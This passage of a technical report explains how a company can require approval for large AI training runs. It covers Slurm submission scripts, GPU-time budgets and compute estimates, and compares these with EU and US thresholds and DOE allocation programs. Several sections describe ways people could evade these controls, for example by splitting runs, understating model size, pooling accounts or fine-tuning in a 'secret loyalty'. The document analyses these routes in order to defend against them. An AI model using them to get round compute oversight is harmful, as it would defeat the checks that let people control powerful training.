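The design also depends on who administers the cluster, since anyone with sufficient permissions can delete an ordinary policy. However, Kubernetes (2026) has introduced policies that the API server loads from files, and nobody can delete these through the API.

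## Blocking unapproved jobs in Slurm

Slurm is a free, open-source scheduler used on many supercomputers and AI clusters. Jette (2008) wrote *acct_policy.c*, the code that applies Slurm's usage limits, at the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. SchedMD, a company that specializes in Slurm, publishes the scheduler's documentation.

The Kubernetes quotas described above cap how many GPUs a team can hold at once. Slurm can also cap the total GPU time a project uses, because supercomputing centers have long had to divide machine time among projects. A company can use this cap to enforce approvals. When the approvers agree to a run, an administrator creates a GPU-time budget that covers it, and Slurm doesn't start large jobs without one.

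### How Slurm groups users and jobs

Slurm divides a cluster's servers into partitions, such as one for servers with H100s and another for servers with older GPUs. Users submit their jobs under accounts, usually one for each team or project, and administrators can place accounts inside larger accounts.

SchedMD's *Resource Limits* defines an association as a combination of a cluster, an account, a user and, optionally, a partition. Administrators attach limits to associations, so the same researcher might be able to use 64 GPUs through one account and 256 through another. Accounts and clusters also have their own associations. To cover new users automatically, administrators can set default limits for a whole cluster or account, according to a SchedMD engineer's reply in *Apply user resource throttling limits to all users* (Jürgen, 2019).

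A quality-of-service class, or QOS, is a named set of rules that a user can request for a job. The QOS affects the job's priority, whether it can displace other jobs, and its resource limits, according to SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)*. Administrators choose which QOSs each association may use, so a QOS can serve as a permit for one training run.

### Checking each submission

A job-submit plugin is code that administrators add to Slurm's central control program. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* specifies that Slurm calls the plugin for every submission, whichever command the user types, and again whenever someone modifies a job. The plugin can change or reject the request.

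Administrators usually write the plugin as a script in Lua, a small programming language. This one uses the same 32-server limit as the Kubernetes example:

```lua
function slurm_job_submit(job_desc, part_list, submit_uid)
  if job_desc.max_nodes == slurm.NO_VAL then
    slurm.log_user("State how many servers the job needs.")
    return slurm.ERROR
  end
  if job_desc.max_nodes > 32 and
     not string.match(job_desc.qos or "", "^approved%-") then
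    slurm.log_user("Jobs on more than 32 servers need an approved QOS.")
    return slurm.ERROR
  end
  return slurm.SUCCESS
end
```

The first test is necessary because the script receives only the values the user stated, before Slurm fills in any defaults. The second test rejects a large job unless it requests a QOS whose name begins with "approved-". Slurm also requires a function for job modifications, which should repeat the size check.

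Like a Kubernetes webhook, the script has to finish quickly. Slurm runs one copy at a time and holds internal locks while the script runs, so a slow script would delay everyone's jobs.

If the script breaks while Slurm is running, Slurm uses the last working version. This keeps a rule in force, but if an administrator makes a typing error while tightening the rule, the old, looser one could stay in place. If the script is invalid when Slurm's control program starts, the program exits, and nobody can submit jobs until someone fixes the script.

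### Limits in the accounting database

The script checks only the name of the QOS. Slurm's accounting database records who may use it and how much they may use. Slurm calls anything it can count, such as a CPU or GPU, a trackable resource (TRES), which explains the names of the most useful limits:

- `GrpTRES` caps the resources that all jobs in an account or QOS can hold at one time.
- `GrpTRESMins` caps their total use in resource-minutes, including past jobs. A job that holds 4,096 GPUs for one minute uses 4,096 GPU-minutes.
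- `MaxTRESPerUser` caps the resources that one person can hold at one time under a QOS.

Over time, Slurm normally reduces the recorded usage it counts against the `GrpTRESMins` limit, so projects regain their allowance. A QOS with the `NoDecay` flag keeps its full usage total, and once its budget runs out, an administrator has to add more.

Slurm usually leaves a job that exceeds a limit waiting in the queue. If the job's QOS has the `DenyOnLimit` flag, Slurm instead rejects the job at submission when that job alone would exceed the limit. The researcher gets an immediate error, and the job can't wait unnoticed and then start because an administrator raised the limit for another reason.

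These limits do nothing unless administrators turn on enforcement with a setting called `AccountingStorageEnforce`. SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual for Slurm's main configuration file, includes these options:

- `associations` blocks jobs from users who have no matching association in the database.
- `limits` enforces the limits and turns on `associations`.
- `qos` requires every job to have a valid QOS and turns on `associations`.
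- `safe` starts a job only if its budget can cover the job's full time limit. It turns on both `limits` and `associations`.

Without `safe`, Slurm can start a job with one GPU-minute left in its budget, then kill it when the budget runs out. Setting `safe` makes the job wait instead. This is better for a training run, which could otherwise waste weeks of computing, and it ensures Slurm never starts a job larger than the approvers agreed to.

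### Which limit applies

Administrators can set the same limit in several places. Slurm searches them in this order and uses the first value it finds:

1. the QOS attached to the partition
2. the job's own QOS
3. the user's association
4. the account's association, then those of any accounts above it
5. the cluster's association
6. the partition's own settings

Slurm goes through the list separately for each limit. If a partition's QOS allows 20 running jobs but sets no limit on submitted jobs, Slurm takes the running-job limit from that QOS and the submitted-job limit from further down the list.

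An approved job can therefore have a higher limit than its account. If the account is capped at 256 GPUs and the approved QOS at 4,096, the job can use 4,096. However, a 256-GPU cap in the partition's QOS would override the 4,096 cap and block the approved run, unless the run's QOS has the `OverPartQOS` flag, which makes the run's QOS take precedence over the partition's.

Time limits and server counts are exceptions, because a job can't exceed the partition's own settings for them without a special flag. Many clusters limit jobs to a few days, so a 30-day job might need that flag. Group limits such as `GrpTRES` are also exceptions, because a tight limit on an account applies even if a user within it has a looser one.

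Administrators also need to check every other QOS that researchers can request. `LimitFactor` multiplies an association's GPU cap, so a forgotten QOS with a factor of 16 would raise a 256-GPU cap to 4,096. `UsageFactor` scales how much of a job's time Slurm counts against the budget, so a job under a QOS with a factor of zero uses none of it.

### Turning an approval into a budget

The example job needs 4,096 GPUs for 30 days, which is 4,096 × 30 × 24 = 2,949,120 GPU-hours, or 176,947,200 GPU-minutes. Slurm can't apply the company's 10^25 FLOP threshold directly, so someone has to convert it into GPU time.

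Administrators begin with three lines in Slurm's configuration file:

```
AccountingStorageTRES=gres/gpu
AccountingStorageEnforce=qos,safe
PriorityType=priority/multifactor
```

The first line makes Slurm track GPUs, which it doesn't do by default. The second turns on enforcement. The third selects the multifactor priority plugin, which `GrpTRESMins` requires.

They then limit ordinary jobs by capping each team's account at 256 GPUs. They also cap the standard QOS, `normal`, at 256 GPUs per person and set its `DenyOnLimit` flag, so that someone who belongs to several teams can't combine the teams' allowances.

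When the required people approve the run, under reference TR-208, an administrator creates its permit:

```
sacctmgr add qos approved-tr208
sacctmgr modify qos approved-tr208 set GrpTRES=gres/gpu=4096 \
    GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=176947200 Flags=DenyOnLimit,NoDecay
sacctmgr add account tr208
sacctmgr modify account tr208 set qos=approved-tr208
sacctmgr add user maria account=tr208
```

Only the new account, `tr208`, can use this QOS, and only researchers the administrator adds can use the account. Maria specifies the account and the QOS when she submits the job.

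Charging the run to her team's everyday account would prevent the team's other jobs from starting until the run ended. Slurm would apply the QOS's higher cap to the approved job, but Jette's code would still count the job's 4,096 GPUs as part of the account's current use. That would put the account over the 256-GPU cap that still applies to the other jobs. The code also adds the use to every account above, so `tr208` should not be placed under the team's account either.

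### What Slurm does with the job

Suppose the QOS and account are in place. Maria's job could have any of these outcomes:

| What she submits | Result |
|---|---|
| 4,096 GPUs for 30 days under `normal` | Refused, because it exceeds the 256-GPU caps |
| The same job under `approved-tr208`, charged to her team's account | Refused, because that account can't use the QOS |
| The same job under `approved-tr208`, charged to `tr208` | Starts when enough servers are free |
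| 8,192 GPUs for 15 days, with approval | Refused, because it exceeds the 4,096-GPU cap |
| 4,096 GPUs for 31 days, with approval | Refused, because it needs 182,845,440 GPU-minutes |
| 2,048 GPUs for 60 days, with approval | Starts, because it needs the same GPU time as the approved job |

The last outcome may surprise the approvers, but the run uses no more GPU time than they agreed to. If the schedule matters to them, the administrator can also set a maximum running time on the QOS.

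#### Restarting after a crash

Suppose the run crashes after exactly 10 days. It has used 58,982,400 GPU-minutes, and 117,964,800 remain. If Maria resubmits the job with its original 30-day limit, Slurm accepts it because `DenyOnLimit` compares the job with the whole budget, which is just large enough. But Slurm does not start the job, because `safe` also subtracts the GPU time already used. Maria has to request 20 days instead. If Slurm itself requeues the failed job, the job won't start either, because it keeps its old time limit.

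A run can also lose work in a crash. If the last saved copy of the model was six hours old, the team must repeat six hours of training, which takes another 24,576 GPU-hours. The run would then run out of budget six hours before it finished. A 5% margin in the original approval would cover 36 hours of repeated work at full size. Otherwise the approvers would have to agree to an increase, and the administrator should then raise the limit by that amount. SchedMD also describes resetting the recorded usage to zero, but that would give the team the entire budget again.

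The team would probably divide the month into shorter jobs. Fifteen two-day jobs would each need 11,796,480 GPU-minutes and together use the same budget. Each could continue from the last saved copy without another human approval, and a crash would affect only one job's time limit.

#### Waiting, expiring and withdrawing approval

A researcher can submit the job before the approvers have decided. The administrator creates the QOS with a GPU-minute budget of zero and does not set `DenyOnLimit`, so the job waits in the queue. If the approvers accept the job, the administrator raises the budget and the job becomes eligible to start. The waiting job holds no quota, unlike a Kueue job waiting for its admission check.

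The QOS can also have an end date. If administrators set the `RequiresReservation` flag, every job that uses the QOS must name a reservation, which is a set of servers set aside for a particular period. The company could reserve 512 servers for five weeks, after which the team could not start another job under the old approval. However, the reserved servers may sit idle if the team isn't ready.

Lowering the budget does not stop a run that has already started. Under `safe`, Slurm lets running jobs continue even if administrators change the limits, and Jette's code does not check those jobs against the budget again. Approvers who change their minds therefore need an administrator to cancel the job. Deleting the `tr208` association is more thorough, because Slurm then immediately cancels all running and waiting jobs under that association.

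### Splitting a run into smaller jobs

The plugin checks what one job declares, while a budget adds up what a project uses across many jobs. If Maria never asks for approval and splits the run into 16 jobs of 32 servers each, as in the Kubernetes example, the script accepts all of them, but the accounting limits allow only one to run at a time.

She could still run the jobs one after another and match the approved run in 480 days. To slow this down further, the company can give each team a GPU-minute budget that replenishes over time. With a budget of 100,000 GPU-hours and recorded usage that halves every two weeks, a team could keep about 206 GPUs busy indefinitely and would need nearly 20 months to match the example job.

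Several people could go faster by combining their allowances, and so could one person who controls the accounts of several AI agents. A shared cap on a group of accounts would limit this, but a cap low enough to stop a determined group might also stop ordinary research.

Neither method ensures that an approved budget is used for the approved model. Anyone in the `tr208` account could use its GPU-minutes on different code or data, unless a further check ties the approval to specific code and data. The same budget also allows more computation on a newer, faster GPU, because GPU-minutes measure only time. The administrator can prevent this by restricting the account to the H100 partition.

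### Problems that administrators report

A script that counts GPUs has to handle every way of requesting them. *Enforcing relative resource restrictions in submission script* (Baney, 2024) describes this problem at the University of Maryland, where administrators wanted to reject jobs that requested more than four CPUs or 48 GB of memory per GPU. Users can request GPUs per server or per job, and can set CPUs or memory directly or in proportion to something else. Slurm stores these choices in different fields. Baney wanted the script to use the total that Slurm calculates, but Slurm had not calculated it when the script ran.

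The script above avoids part of this problem by counting servers, and the accounting limits avoid more of it because Slurm applies them to the calculated total. The script could also miss an approval reference for an interactive job if the researcher puts it in an environment variable, a named setting passed to a program. Only `sbatch`, the command for unattended jobs, sends these variables to the control program, and researchers start interactive jobs with other commands.

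SchedMD also warns that a user capped at one GPU of a particular model can get two by requesting "two GPUs" without naming the model. It suggests using a Lua script to reject requests that don't name a model. For the example job, it is simpler to set the budget on GPUs of any kind, as the commands above do.

Administrators also disagree, or are at least confused, about when Slurm refuses a job. Mevik (2019), in *Checking RawUsage against GrpTRESMins*, explains that `safe` stops a job from starting but doesn't stop a user from submitting it, and recommends a Lua script to block submission. Nielsen (2023), in *Terminating Jobs based on GrpTRESMins*, replies to an administrator whose test job started and then died when it crossed its limit. Nielsen thinks such a job should not have started. That is true with `safe`, but SchedMD says that without it, Slurm starts such jobs and kills them when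 they reach the limit.

Limits that appear to be in place but have no effect are more worrying. In *How to implement resource restriction for diffrent slurm users*, Nielsen (2022) answers someone who had set a CPU-minute budget to zero and found that jobs still ran. Jette's code holds such jobs when enforcement is on, and Nielsen first suggested checking that setting. But in *Setting QoS with slurm 24.05.7* (2025), an administrator had turned on `limits` and `qos`, confirmed the setting on all seven machines and restarted Slurm, and a 400-core, 24-hour job that should have exceeded the new limits still started.

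Wilczek (2024), in *Strict GrpTRESMins limit*, wanted to give each user a fixed number of GPU-minutes that would not replenish, so that users who ran out would have to ask for more. An approval rule needs almost exactly this kind of budget. The configuration included `safe` and turned off decay, but one user with a limit of 10,000 GPU-minutes used 184,311 in about 13 days. Wilczek did not know why. One possible explanation is that the limit belonged to an association for a single partition, while the usage figure may have covered the whole cluster, so the user could have spent most of that time in partitions where the limit didn't apply.

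Even experienced administrators find Slurm's resource limits difficult. Thompson (2023), in *Resource LImits*, could see Slurm counting the resources in use during a job but not the accumulated minutes. Jason Simms, who had managed Slurm for a few years, replied that he still did not understand well how to limit resources.

A company should therefore test its limits with real jobs before it relies on them. An administrator could create a QOS with a budget of 60 GPU-minutes, run a one-GPU job for 40 minutes, and then submit a second one-GPU job that requests 30 minutes. The second job should stay in the queue. Repeating the test in every partition, and after each upgrade or configuration change, would catch a limit that covers only part of the cluster.

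## Estimating a training job's compute before it runs

The Kubernetes and Slurm examples replaced the company's 10^25 FLOP threshold with quantities a scheduler can count, such as servers and GPU-minutes. To apply the threshold itself, the company has to estimate a job's FLOP when the researcher submits it. One standard method starts from the chips and how long they will run, and the other from the size of the model and its training data.

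Whether the example job of 4,096 H100s for 30 days exceeds the threshold depends on how its compute is estimated. The chips' maximum possible compute over that period is slightly above the threshold, but the model the researcher plans to train needs less than half the threshold.

### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware estimate multiplies four numbers:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization

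Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that a chip can perform in a given number format. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, it is 989 trillion. This is the "dense" figure, which leaves out a faster mode for models with half their parameters set to zero in a fixed pattern. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.)

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts it between 20% and 60% for language models. The chips spend the rest of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

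Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the example job's ceiling is 4,096 × 989 × 10^12 × 2,592,000, or about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. Realistic utilization brings it well below the threshold:

| Utilization | Estimate in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ceiling) | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 60% | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 40% | 4.2 × 10^24 | No |
| 20% | 2.1 × 10^24 | No |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the job would need about 95% utilization to reach 10^25. At 40%, it would have to run for 71 days.

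### Estimating from the model

The other method uses the model's design. For a dense transformer, the standard kind of language model in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), the estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations that each parameter requires for each token:

1. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction. The chip multiplies the parameter by an input value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations.
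2. In the backward pass, the program works out how changing the parameter would affect the error in that prediction. This takes another multiplication and addition.
3. The program also passes the error back to earlier layers of the model, so that it can do the same for their parameters. That takes two more operations.

Updating the parameters adds very little compute, because the program does it once for a large batch of tokens. The program can skip the second step for frozen parameters, which training leaves unchanged, so the 6 becomes a 4 for them. A fine-tuning job that freezes nearly the whole model therefore needs about a third less compute per token.

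Suppose the researcher wants to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12), or 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the hardware estimate at 40% utilization.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, which takes more compute as texts get longer. The omission usually matters little. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

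### How accurate the estimates are

Most published comparisons of the two methods cover finished runs. Erben and colleagues report that the methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 (± 0.68) for 23 models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. They also cite a 2022 analysis in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even though the analysts had to guess some inputs.

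These comparisons show how much two calculations of compute differ for jobs that have already run. A check at launch needs a forecast, and there is much less public evidence on how accurate forecasts are. AI companies seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders have little to compare a forecast with.

Forecasts should improve as the launch approaches. In Erben and colleagues' timeline, a company planning its infrastructure 3 to 12 months ahead knows only roughly how large the model will be. Two to six weeks before launch, it runs smaller trial versions, which make the estimates more reliable. In the last two weeks, once it has fixed the configuration and committed the chips, it can estimate compute with high confidence. This timeline is approximate because companies keep most of their development process private.

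Hardware failures can be frequent without changing total compute much. During Llama 3's training run, a GPU failed about every three hours, but this reduced utilization by only an estimated 1%.

The time limit in a request is a poor forecast of how long the job will run. Schedulers usually kill jobs that reach their limit, so a team that expects to need 22 days has good reason to ask for 30. Kunkerkar's overestimates on Kueue showed that predicting when a job will start is even harder, because the start time also depends on other people's jobs.

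### Which estimate the check should use

A launch-time check should use the hardware ceiling, because the scheduler controls how many chips a job gets and can stop it at its time limit. The model formula relies on parameter and token counts that the requester reports and the scheduler cannot enforce. Someone planning a secret run could report a tenth of the real parameter count, and the formula would give a tenth of the real compute.

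The estimate can also be too low if a researcher understates utilization, the share of the hardware's peak throughput that the job achieves. If the researcher claims 30% and the job achieves 50%, it does two-thirds more computation than the check allowed for. Assuming 100% utilization prevents this, because no job can exceed the hardware's peak.

The ceiling can also be converted into a GPU-hour limit, which Slurm can apply directly. An H100 running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 2.81 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, so that is the limit for H100s, and faster chips need a lower one. The example job requests 2.95 million GPU-hours, which is over the limit, so it needs approval.

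The drawback is false alarms, where the ceiling requires approval for jobs that would have stayed below the threshold. At 40% utilization, a job needs about 7 million GPU-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, so every job between 2.81 million and 7 million GPU-hours would be a false alarm. On 4,096 GPUs, such a job would run for about 29 to 71 days.

Few jobs are that large, and a false alarm only means that several people spend some time reading a proposal. No chips need to sit idle if the team requests approval during its trial runs, weeks before launch. Approvers who see mostly harmless requests may start signing without reading them. Even so, missing a secret run would be much worse than reviewing a few ordinary ones.

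A company could cut false alarms by assuming 60% utilization, the top of the published range. The limit would rise to about 4.7 million GPU-hours, so the example job would no longer need approval. That would be reasonable if the company were concerned only about honest mistakes.

The model formula still helps approvers evaluate a request. If a team requests 4,096 GPUs for 30 days to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies a utilization of only 4%. Either the team has asked for far too many chips or it has described the wrong model, and an approver should find out which.

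Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators combine the two estimates using the harmonic mean, which leans towards the smaller number. This would be a bad choice for a launch-time check. In the example just given, the harmonic mean of the hardware estimate (4.2 × 10^24) and the model estimate (4.2 × 10^23) is about 7.6 × 10^23, so understating the model's size would still lower the combined estimate by more than 80%.

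### The European Commission's counting rules

The most detailed official method comes from the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra safety duties. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it.

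Under the guidelines, companies should estimate total compute before starting the main pre-training run, on the grounds that they have to plan and allocate the chips by then anyway. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep monitoring actual and expected use, in case the total later crosses it.

Companies may choose any estimation method, and the guidelines set out both formulas. In one worked example, a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s. The European Commission uses the same peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, assumes 50% utilization and estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, the earlier example job would use about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

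An estimate must be accurate, in the company's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The company therefore shouldn't report the ceiling for the example job, which is two and a half times the likely total. A company that bases its approval rule on best estimates should also allow for this margin. A job estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could use 1.04 × 10^25, so the company should require approval for jobs estimated at about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP or more.

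#### What goes into the total

The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning as well as the main run. The rule also covers compute used to generate synthetic training data (text written by a model), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

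The guidelines allow companies to leave out several other uses:

- testing a model without improving it
- exploratory research whose only product is what the staff learned
- training a separate model that scores the main model's answers
- training a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate
- repeating calculations to save memory

Chips can perform more operations than the model formula implies. To save memory, a training program may discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If it recalculates all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six.

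Experts disagree about whether to count some kinds of compute, so the same run could have two defensible totals. For example, Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any synthetic data that could be reused to train other models, even if the data is private.

A scheduler can't apply most of these exclusions because it can detect that a job requests 512 servers, but not whether the job will train a model or test one. A company should count every large job when deciding which jobs need approval, and leave the exclusions to the staff who report to regulators.

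### Jobs that break the estimates

#### Lower-precision arithmetic

An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the European Commission counts operations the same way in any number format. With 8-bit numbers, the example job could perform at most about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and would cross the threshold at 48% utilization.

A GPU request does not specify which number format the program will use. When a job mixes formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overestimate the total. Applying this rule at launch means assuming that every H100 job uses 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the limit to 1.4 million GPU-hours. A run on 4,096 GPUs would then need approval if it lasted longer than about 14 days.

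Keeping the limit at 2.81 million assumes that no 8-bit job will exceed 50% utilization. An honest team might never exceed that, but the stricter limit is safer against someone trying to avoid the rule.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so the model formula should count only the parameters used per token. A model with 700 billion parameters that uses 70 billion per token needs 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens, the same as the dense model in the example. Entering all 700 billion would give 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP and make the job appear far above the threshold. The hardware ceiling is the same either way because it doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

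#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the answers, so the model formula gives too low an estimate if it includes only the tokens used for training.

Suppose a model generates 100 answers of equal length and trains on 10 of them. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, while training on a token takes six. Generation takes 100 × 2 = 200 units of compute, and training takes 10 × 6 = 60. An estimate that counted only the training on those 10 answers would be less than a quarter of the total.

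The hardware ceiling includes both kinds of work if they happen in the same job. But a company may generate the answers in a separate job on other servers, and checking each job alone would again cover only part of the run. One remedy is to make both jobs draw on the same project budget, as in Slurm.

Outsiders know little about how much compute companies use for reinforcement learning. Of the reasoning-model developers that Erben and colleagues considered, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had described its training in detail, and reinforcement learning made up a significant portion of its total training compute.

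#### Restarts and extensions

Unlike the hardware method, the model formula leaves out work that a run repeats after a crash, because the number of tokens in the training plan stays the same. A check that treated every restart as a new 30-day job would overcount by including the same month several times. Adding up the hours actually used avoids both errors.

Extending a job's time limit is more dangerous. A researcher could request 4,096 GPUs for 28 days, which allows at most 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision and needs no approval under the 2.81-million-hour limit. If an administrator later extended the job to 80 days, it would reach about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP even at 40% utilization. The check therefore has to cover changes to a job's time limit as well as changes to its size, and it should count the whole job, including the part that has already run.

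#### Runs that continue an earlier model

A job can start from an existing model. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and then trains it further with 3 × 10^24, the total crosses the threshold even though neither job does alone. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a new model starts from. To do the same, a launch-time check would have to identify the saved model a job will load and find how much compute went into it.

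Counting this way also means that once a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, every later job that changes it is above the threshold, even a ten-minute fine-tuning experiment. Requiring several approvals for each of these jobs would halt research.

A similar question arises under the guidelines when one company modifies another's model. The second company counts as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original's compute, and the original is in the high-impact class, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The example job would exceed this limit.

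An AI company could adopt a similar rule for its own finished models, but with a much smaller fraction. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the company's threshold for training a model from scratch. No practical fraction would catch the small fine-tuning jobs that can install a secret loyalty, so the company also needs other controls on who can modify its most capable models.

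### Thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The law has applied since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *California is instituting new compliance obligations*. The example job would use about 4% of that threshold at 40% utilization. At the same utilization, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The AI company xAI had a cluster of that size in July 2024.

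The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a company can't stay below the threshold by switching number formats. It is much less detailed than the EU guidelines; for example, it gives no margin of error and does not mention discarded samples.

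SB 53 covers a developer that has started training a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. A company therefore needs a compute estimate by the time a large run begins, even though the law does not require anyone to approve the run.

New York's RAISE Act is now close to the Californian law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the same threshold of 10^26 operations, with later training counted toward the total. The bill text published by the New York State Senate has the same wording about the computing power a developer intends to use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois has since enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating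 the Frontier* (2026).

Congress could still override these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June proposal to do so. SB 53 was still in force in mid-November, when Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) listed it among the state's current laws.

California may also change its threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how easily they can tell, and whether outsiders can verify it. A hardware count does well on all three criteria, because a cloud provider could confirm the number of chips and hours used without learning anything about the model's design.

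## How national supercomputing centers approve and ration compute

For decades, public supercomputing centers have turned committee decisions into budgets of machine time, like the Slurm budget an administrator created for Maria's run. They do this because scientists want more time than the machines can provide, not because anyone fears what a computation might produce. But they have had to make the same decisions as a company that wants approvals for training runs, including who reviews a request, how much scrutiny a small request deserves, and what happens when a project uses more time than its budget allows.

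The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs one of the largest such programs, INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). The program began in 2004 with three projects, according to Berkeley Lab. It now awards up to 60% of the time on two of the world's most powerful supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory. Some of that time already goes to training AI models. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) lists a 2025 award of 770,000 node-hours on Aurora for AuroraGPT, a large model for scientific work. A node-hour is one server reserved for one hour.

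### How INCITE chooses projects

Researchers from any country can apply, whether they work at a university, a government laboratory or a company, and regardless of who funds them. A company may keep its results proprietary if it pays the full cost of the computing, but it goes through the same peer review as other applicants.

In its call for 2027 projects, INCITE expects most awards to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours per machine. The example job from earlier would fit in that range. Each Frontier server has four accelerators, so a run on 4,096 of them for 30 days would occupy 1,024 servers and use 737,280 node-hours. (Frontier's accelerators are slower than H100s, so the run would do less computation.)

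Each proposal goes through two separate reviews:

- An international panel of experts in the field judges its scientific merit, its methods and milestones, the team's qualifications, and whether the amount of time is reasonable. OLCF notes that a data and AI panel joins in when appropriate.
- Staff at the computing centers judge whether the team is technically ready and whether the machine suits the work. They rely on evidence such as benchmark results from smaller runs.

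This division would suit an AI company, because the people best placed to decide whether a model should be built may not know whether it needs 4,096 GPUs or 400, which an engineer can work out from the trial results.

An awards committee makes the final choice, using the panel's rankings and giving the most weight to potential impact. The committee consists of INCITE's manager, the directors and science directors of the two centers, and other senior managers, so the outside experts on the panel only advise. This is a sensible way to divide time among scientists, but an approval rule that guards against executives needs reviewers who can stop a run, not just rank it lower.

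INCITE also publishes the questions its reviewers answer, which is fair to applicants and probably improves their proposals. Knowing the questions would also help a dishonest applicant write a convincing proposal, so a company that published its criteria should not rely on the proposal alone.

For 2026, the INCITE program received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine. It awarded time to 75 projects (INCITE, 2025). Awards can last up to three years, but reviewers check each year whether multiyear projects have met their milestones or changed their scope.

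### Smaller and faster routes

Two other programs share out the rest of the time on the DOE's leadership machines. INCITE (2025) gives the shares in its policies, and the sizes below are for Frontier:

| Program | Share | Size of award | Applications | Who manages it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 60% | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | Once a year | INCITE's management committee |
| ALCC | 30% | At most 2 million node-hours | Once a year | DOE Office of Science |
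| Director's Discretion | 10% | Typically 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours | Any time | The center's management |

The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) also uses peer review, but favors work that serves the DOE's mission, including responses to national emergencies. In July 2025, the Department of Energy (2025) announced ALCC awards of over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects. According to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*, reviewers do not consider requests above a set maximum.

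Director's Discretion is the fast track for small requests. It mostly serves teams preparing for the larger programs, for instance by testing whether their code runs well on thousands of accelerators. An AI company could use a similar track for the trial runs that precede a large training run.

Other public programs sort requests by size. ACCESS, which the US National Science Foundation funds to allocate time on academic supercomputers, requires only a short description for small projects and sends the largest requests to a review panel. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, has separate tracks for AI companies with small and large needs, and answers the small requests sooner. The National AI Research Resource, which the US government launched as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers computing resources that agencies and technology companies supply.

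#### The director's reserve

Even when a center's director controls a reserve of compute, the director may not be free to allocate it without approval. OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* states that a Resource Utilization Council and independent referees review and approve every discretionary request.

The discretionary reserve is still large. ALCC has 20 million node-hours to award on Frontier. If that is 30% of the total, the discretionary 10% is about 6.7 million, enough for nine runs the size of the example. Scientists can accept this because the worst likely outcome is that a director favors a mediocre project. In an AI company, a chief executive with a reserve that size could train a frontier model without anyone else's approval. A company that keeps a reserve for quick decisions should cap each award well below its approval threshold and limit how much any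 one person can draw from the reserve in a year.

### From an award to a balance

A project that wins an INCITE award must complete several more steps before anyone can run a job. At Oak Ridge, the project's lead scientist first signs an agreement, and the laboratory reviews the project for sensitive data and export-controlled technology. The scientist's institution must also have a user agreement with the laboratory's operator. The scientist then goes through a personnel check, which can take 15 days or more.

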